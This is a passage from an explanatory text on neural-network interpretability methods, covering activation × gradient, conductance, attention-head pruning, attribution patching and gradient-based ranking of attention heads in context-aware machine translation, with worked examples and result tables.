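Activation × gradient therefore estimates the effect of ablating a neuron, just as gradient × input estimates the effect of erasing a word. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, zeroing it should lower the score by about 0.2. The estimate has the same faults as zeroing, such as the false information that a zero can introduce.

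The same products can score either words or neurons. Suppose the encoder's last layer has only two neurons, with these invented products for the output word "arrived":

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| kam | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| an | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum for the neuron | 0.50 | −0.05 | |

The row sums are gradient × activation scores for the source positions. The column sums estimate the effect of zeroing a neuron at every source word, as Bau and colleagues did in their ablations.

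### Conductance

Activation × gradient depends on the slope at a single point, so saturation affects it as much as it affects gradient × input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to neurons to avoid this. The conductance of a neuron $y$ is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

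The integral runs along the same path as for integrated gradients. The expression on the right follows from the chain rule. It multiplies the neuron's small change at each step by the slope of the score at the neuron, then adds up the products. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derived this equivalence. Conductance takes much less computation this way, because one forward and one backward pass per step cover all neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues had used the longer formula, which scaled so poorly that they limited one of their tests to 100 images.

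Conductance also corrects scores that are too large. If $S = \max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y = 1.1$, the output is 0.1, but activation × gradient gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. With a reference of zero, the conductance is 0.1.

The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to $S(x) - S(x')$ if all the information passes through that layer. In a translation model, this holds for the encoder's final vectors when only the source changes along the path. It does not hold for the neurons inside a feed-forward layer, because the residual connection carries information past them.

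Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier and a sentiment classifier, both convolutional, and scored whole filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places). They compared it with three other measures. One of them, internal influence, averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the neuron's change. The table gives each measure's correlation with the effect of ablating single filters. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the five highest-scoring filters and has to choose among five kinds of image:

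| Measure | Ablation, images | Ablation, sentiment | Accuracy with five filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% |

Activation × gradient matches ablation best, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider an artefact of ablating filters one at a time. The match still shows that the linear estimate was accurate in these two networks. Conductance does best in the classifier test, although with 20 filters its lead shrinks to 87.8% against 84.4%. The activation alone gives almost no information about a filter's effect, partly because it cannot show whether the filter raises or lowers the score.

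### Which attention heads can a translation model lose?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied activation × gradient to the attention heads of a translation model. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off. A head's importance is the average size of the derivative of the training loss $L$ with respect to this variable:

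$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output for example $x$. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head that strongly helps on some sentences and strongly hurts on others could score close to zero.

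Their model was the large version of the original Transformer, trained to translate English into French. It has six encoder and six decoder layers with 16 heads for each type of attention, 288 heads in total. When they switched off single heads in the encoder, only 8 of the 96 changed BLEU significantly, and half of those changes were improvements. They also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This barely lowered BLEU for most layers, but doing it to the last cross-attention layer lowered the model's BLEU of 36 by 13.6 points.

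Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% without a noticeable loss, but BLEU fell sharply beyond that. Cross-attention was the most sensitive to pruning. Removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU when only 20% of the heads were left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention.

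Removing heads in the order of $I_h$ gave better results than using the order from the single-head ablations, even though $I_h$ only estimates the effect of an ablation. Most single ablations changed BLEU by about a tenth of a point, so their order was probably mostly noise. The gradient score uses the loss, which changes with small shifts in probability even when the translation stays the same. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) applies integrated gradients to the attention weights. Removing heads by these scores also worked much better than removing them by single-head ablation, and about as well as using activation × gradient.

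The number of heads a model can lose also depends on how long it has trained. In a smaller German-English model, Michel and colleagues found that all heads mattered about equally in the first two epochs (passes through the training data). From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score after losing up to 40% of its heads.

Importance scores go out of date as soon as the model changes. If two heads do the same job, both can have low scores until one is removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recomputes the scores after each removal.

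### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, instead of setting it to zero. To find the neurons that distinguish "yesterday" from "today", a researcher could run the model on "Gestern kam Anna an" and insert activations from "Heute kam Anna an", one neuron at a time. This avoids the most obvious problem with zeros, because the neuron takes each inserted value on a real sentence.

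Attribution patching estimates the results from gradients. If $a$ is the part's activation on the original input and $a'$ its activation on the other one, the estimated change in the score is

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

With $a' = 0$, this is activation × gradient with the opposite sign. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every part of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Without the gradient method, each activation would need its own forward pass.

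Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the method misses important parts. One is saturated attention. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the query or key hardly affects the attention weights, although fully replacing the query or key might redirect them completely. They solve this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

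The other reason is cancellation. A neuron may raise the score directly and lower it by almost as much through later layers, so a small error in either estimate can make the total far too small. To counter this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. They also recommend checking the highest-ranked parts with real patching. This check removes false positives but cannot recover important parts with low gradient scores.

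Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching in a small language model that completes descriptions of Python functions. They scored the connections between parts rather than the parts themselves. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large on average. Even so, across three tasks, ranking connections by their estimates was better overall than a slower search based on real patching at finding the connections researchers had previously identified.

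The choice of target score also matters. Syed and colleagues warn against using the divergence between the model's original and changed predictions. Before any change, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

#### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five parts with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it ran from 7% to 69%. They trace most of it to non-linear steps in later layers, not to the part being patched, and correct it with the next term of the Taylor expansion:

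$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the part's activation. The software never has to build it, because one additional backward pass gives the product $H\delta$. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. These are four of their results, where "names" means completing a sentence with the right one of two names:

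| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction usually helps, but in Pythia-410M the replacement was so large that a single step made the estimate much worse. On factual questions, the error was still about half of the range even with five steps.

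A high ratio of the correction to the original estimate, $|\delta^{\top} H \delta| / (2|\hat\Delta|)$, can indicate that the estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, flagging parts with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flags were correct. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

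### One example for all the methods

Suppose that a target score depends on two neurons through $S = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, and both have an activation of 1. A third neuron, $h_3$, records the length of the source sentence. Every independently trained model develops such a neuron, but the score does not depend on it. The methods then give:

| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
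| Zeroing one neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation between models | varies | varies | high |

Zeroing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the model needs at least one of them, as it did with the two words in "zwei Katzen". Activation × gradient does not show this because it estimates the effect of zeroing one neuron at a time, which it correctly gives as zero. The second-order correction does not show it either, because the second derivatives are also zero here.

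Correlation ignores the score. It ranks $h_3$ highly because the same neuron appears in every model, while the ranks of $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on whether other models store the same information in single neurons. Ablating $h_3$ alone would show that it has no effect. But if it were one of the top 50 neurons that Bau and colleagues zeroed together, the effect of the other 49 would hide this.

Neurons that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If $S = h_1 h_2$ and both activations are again 1, ablation and activation × gradient both assign each neuron the full score of 1. This is the same double counting that occurs with the weights and values in attention. Integrated gradients again assigns each neuron 0.5.

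In practice, the methods also differ in what they need and what they cost:

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between models | Which neurons do separately trained models share? | Text and several trained models | One forward pass per sentence and model | Ranks shared but unused neurons highly |
| Ablation | How much worse is the output without this part? | Text, with human translations if BLEU is the measure | One run per part or group of parts | Misses parts that can replace each other |
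| Activation × gradient | Roughly what would zeroing this part do? | Text and a target score | One forward and one backward pass for all parts | Wrong where the model is strongly non-linear |
| Conductance | How much of the change from a reference input flows through this neuron? | Text, a target score and a reference input | One forward and one backward pass per step | Depends on the reference input |
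| Attribution patching | Roughly what would this part's activation from another input do? | Pairs of inputs and a target score | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all parts | Misses parts behind saturated attention |

Because gradients take less compute than ablation or patching, it seems sensible to use them to shortlist neurons and attention heads, then check the shortlist with ablation or patching, preferably in groups as well as individually.

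### Finding the heads that use context

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) uses such a shortlist to find the attention heads that help language models translate with context. Suppose a model has to translate "It fell" after a sentence about a lamp. German "Lampe" is feminine, so "it" must become "sie", not "er" or "es". The researchers give the model the same German sentence with each pronoun and count a success if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct version. Their main test set, ContraPro, has 12,000 examples of this kind.

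To measure what a head could contribute, they force it to attend to a particular word. For example, when the model predicts the pronoun, they set the head's attention weight on "Lampe" to 0.99, keep the other words' weights in the same proportions, and measure the change in accuracy. Unlike ablation, which tests whether accuracy depends on what a head already does, this tests whether accuracy would improve if the head did something more.

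The analysis covers ten links between words, such as the link from the German pronoun to the noun it refers to, or to the English pronoun. EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual language model, has 384 attention heads, so testing every combination of head and link takes 3,840 runs through the test set.

#### A loss for choosing between pronouns

The gradient method replaces most of these runs. For each example, it computes a margin loss from the probabilities of the correct word $c$ and the wrong words $w_i$:

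$$L = \max\!\big(0,\; \mu - P(c) + \max_i P(w_i)\big)$$

Maka and colleagues set the margin $\mu$ to 0, so the loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong word a higher probability than the correct one. If "er" has a probability of 0.5 and the correct "sie" has 0.3, the loss is 0.2. If "sie" has the highest probability, the loss is 0 and the example has no influence on the ranking. Like a contrastive score for input words, the loss depends on the difference between rival words.

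The backward pass gives the derivative of this loss with respect to every attention weight. Maka and colleagues reverse its sign, so that a high value means more attention should reduce the loss, and average it over the test set. They do not multiply the derivative by the attention weight. This suits their question, because multiplying would give a score close to zero to any head that currently gives little attention to "Lampe", however much more attention could help.

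#### How well the ranking works

They checked the ranking against complete sets of runs with forced attention. A combination of head and link counted as helpful if it raised accuracy by more than the 99% confidence interval, which is about 0.8 percentage points for EuroLLM 1.7B. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful combinations come first and close to 0 if they are scattered far down the list. The number of sentences is the amount of preceding context:

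| Loss | EuroLLM 1.7B, five sentences | EuroLLM 1.7B, one sentence | EuroLLM 9B, five sentences | Gemma 3 1B, five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of the correct word | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Difference in probability | 0.423 | 0.509 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| Difference in log-probability | 0.444 | 0.591 | 0.467 | 0.314 |
| Margin loss | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.561 | 0.451 |

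The plain log-likelihood, the usual training loss, is almost useless here, probably because many heads can make any pronoun more probable, which raises the probability of "sie" without helping the model choose it over "er". Contrasting the two words gives most of the improvement. The margin loss usually improves the results further, probably because it focuses on the examples that the model gets wrong, where accuracy can still rise.

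The gradients predict gains in accuracy much better than losses. For EuroLLM 1.7B with five sentences of context, their correlation with the change in accuracy is 0.70 among the combinations that raised accuracy and 0.27 among the others. Maka and colleagues explain that forcing a head to attend to one word takes attention away from others, which may be the ones the head needs. The derivative for a single attention weight leaves out this side effect.

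They also forced three heads to attend to a word with weights from 0.01 to 0.99 and examined how the gradients changed. On single examples, the gradient often rose and fell and even changed sign, so one sentence is a poor basis for judging a head. Averaged over the test set, the gradient changed steadily in one direction. The averaging resembles SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but it uses real sentences instead of artificial points around one sentence.

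Because the ranking is imperfect, Maka and colleagues still test the top 3% of combinations by forcing attention. This takes over 96% less computation than testing them all. For EuroLLM 9B on ContraPro, they estimate 175 GPU hours instead of 5,824. This let them extend the analysis to 50 combinations of model, language pair and type of ambiguity. Most of these have no complete set of runs for comparison, so nobody knows how many helpful heads the shortlist left out.

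#### Heads with attention but no effect

Some heads already attend strongly to a relevant word, but forcing them to attend to it more does not raise accuracy. They might already contribute as much as they can, in which case reducing their attention to the word should lower accuracy. Maka and colleagues tested this with two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B. Accuracy stayed within the confidence interval even at an attention weight of 0.01.

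They suspect redundancy, since other heads attend to related words and could take over. The heads would then be like $h_1$ and $h_2$ above, where neither neuron matters alone. But they could also be like $h_3$ and have no influence on the choice of pronoun. Reducing the attention of several of these heads together would help distinguish the two explanations.

Other heads helped with more than one link, and sometimes with several languages or types of ambiguity. Maka and colleagues call them general-purpose heads and suggest that the information they add to the hidden vectors is useful for several tasks.

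#### Making the change permanent

Forcing attention is an artificial intervention, so the researchers also trained EuroLLM 1.7B to attend to the chosen words by itself. They adjusted only the query and key weights in the selected head's layer. Without this training, the model's accuracy on ContraPro with one sentence of context was 83.1%. The largest gain from training was 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.8 from forcing the same head. The combination that gained most from forcing, 3.6 points, gained only 1.0 from training.

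Training hardly changed general translation quality. On 10,000 other examples, the four trained versions had BLEU scores between 20.9 and 21.4, compared with 21.4 before training. This suggests the helpful heads are useful beyond the test, although forcing attention does not reliably predict how much training will achieve.

#### Limits

The method requires knowing which words should be linked. The test sets for politeness and for missing words that affect a noun's ending do not mark the relevant context words, so Maka and colleagues could test only two of the ten links on those sets. None of the accuracy gains from these tests were statistically significant. For EuroLLM 9B, they checked the ranking on only the five links that had worked best in the smaller model.

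The margin loss was also not always the best choice. With one sentence of context, the difference in log-probability did better on EuroLLM 1.7B. It also did better on Qwen 2.5 1.5B when German needed a main verb that English leaves out (0.517 against 0.483).

Finally, the margin loss is useful only if the model makes enough mistakes. When Maka and colleagues tested EuroLLM 1.7B on completing a sentence with the right name, it was correct 99.9% of the time, so the margin loss would have been zero for almost every example. They instead used the difference in log-probability and measured the change in the gap between the two names' logits, which gave an average precision of 0.65.
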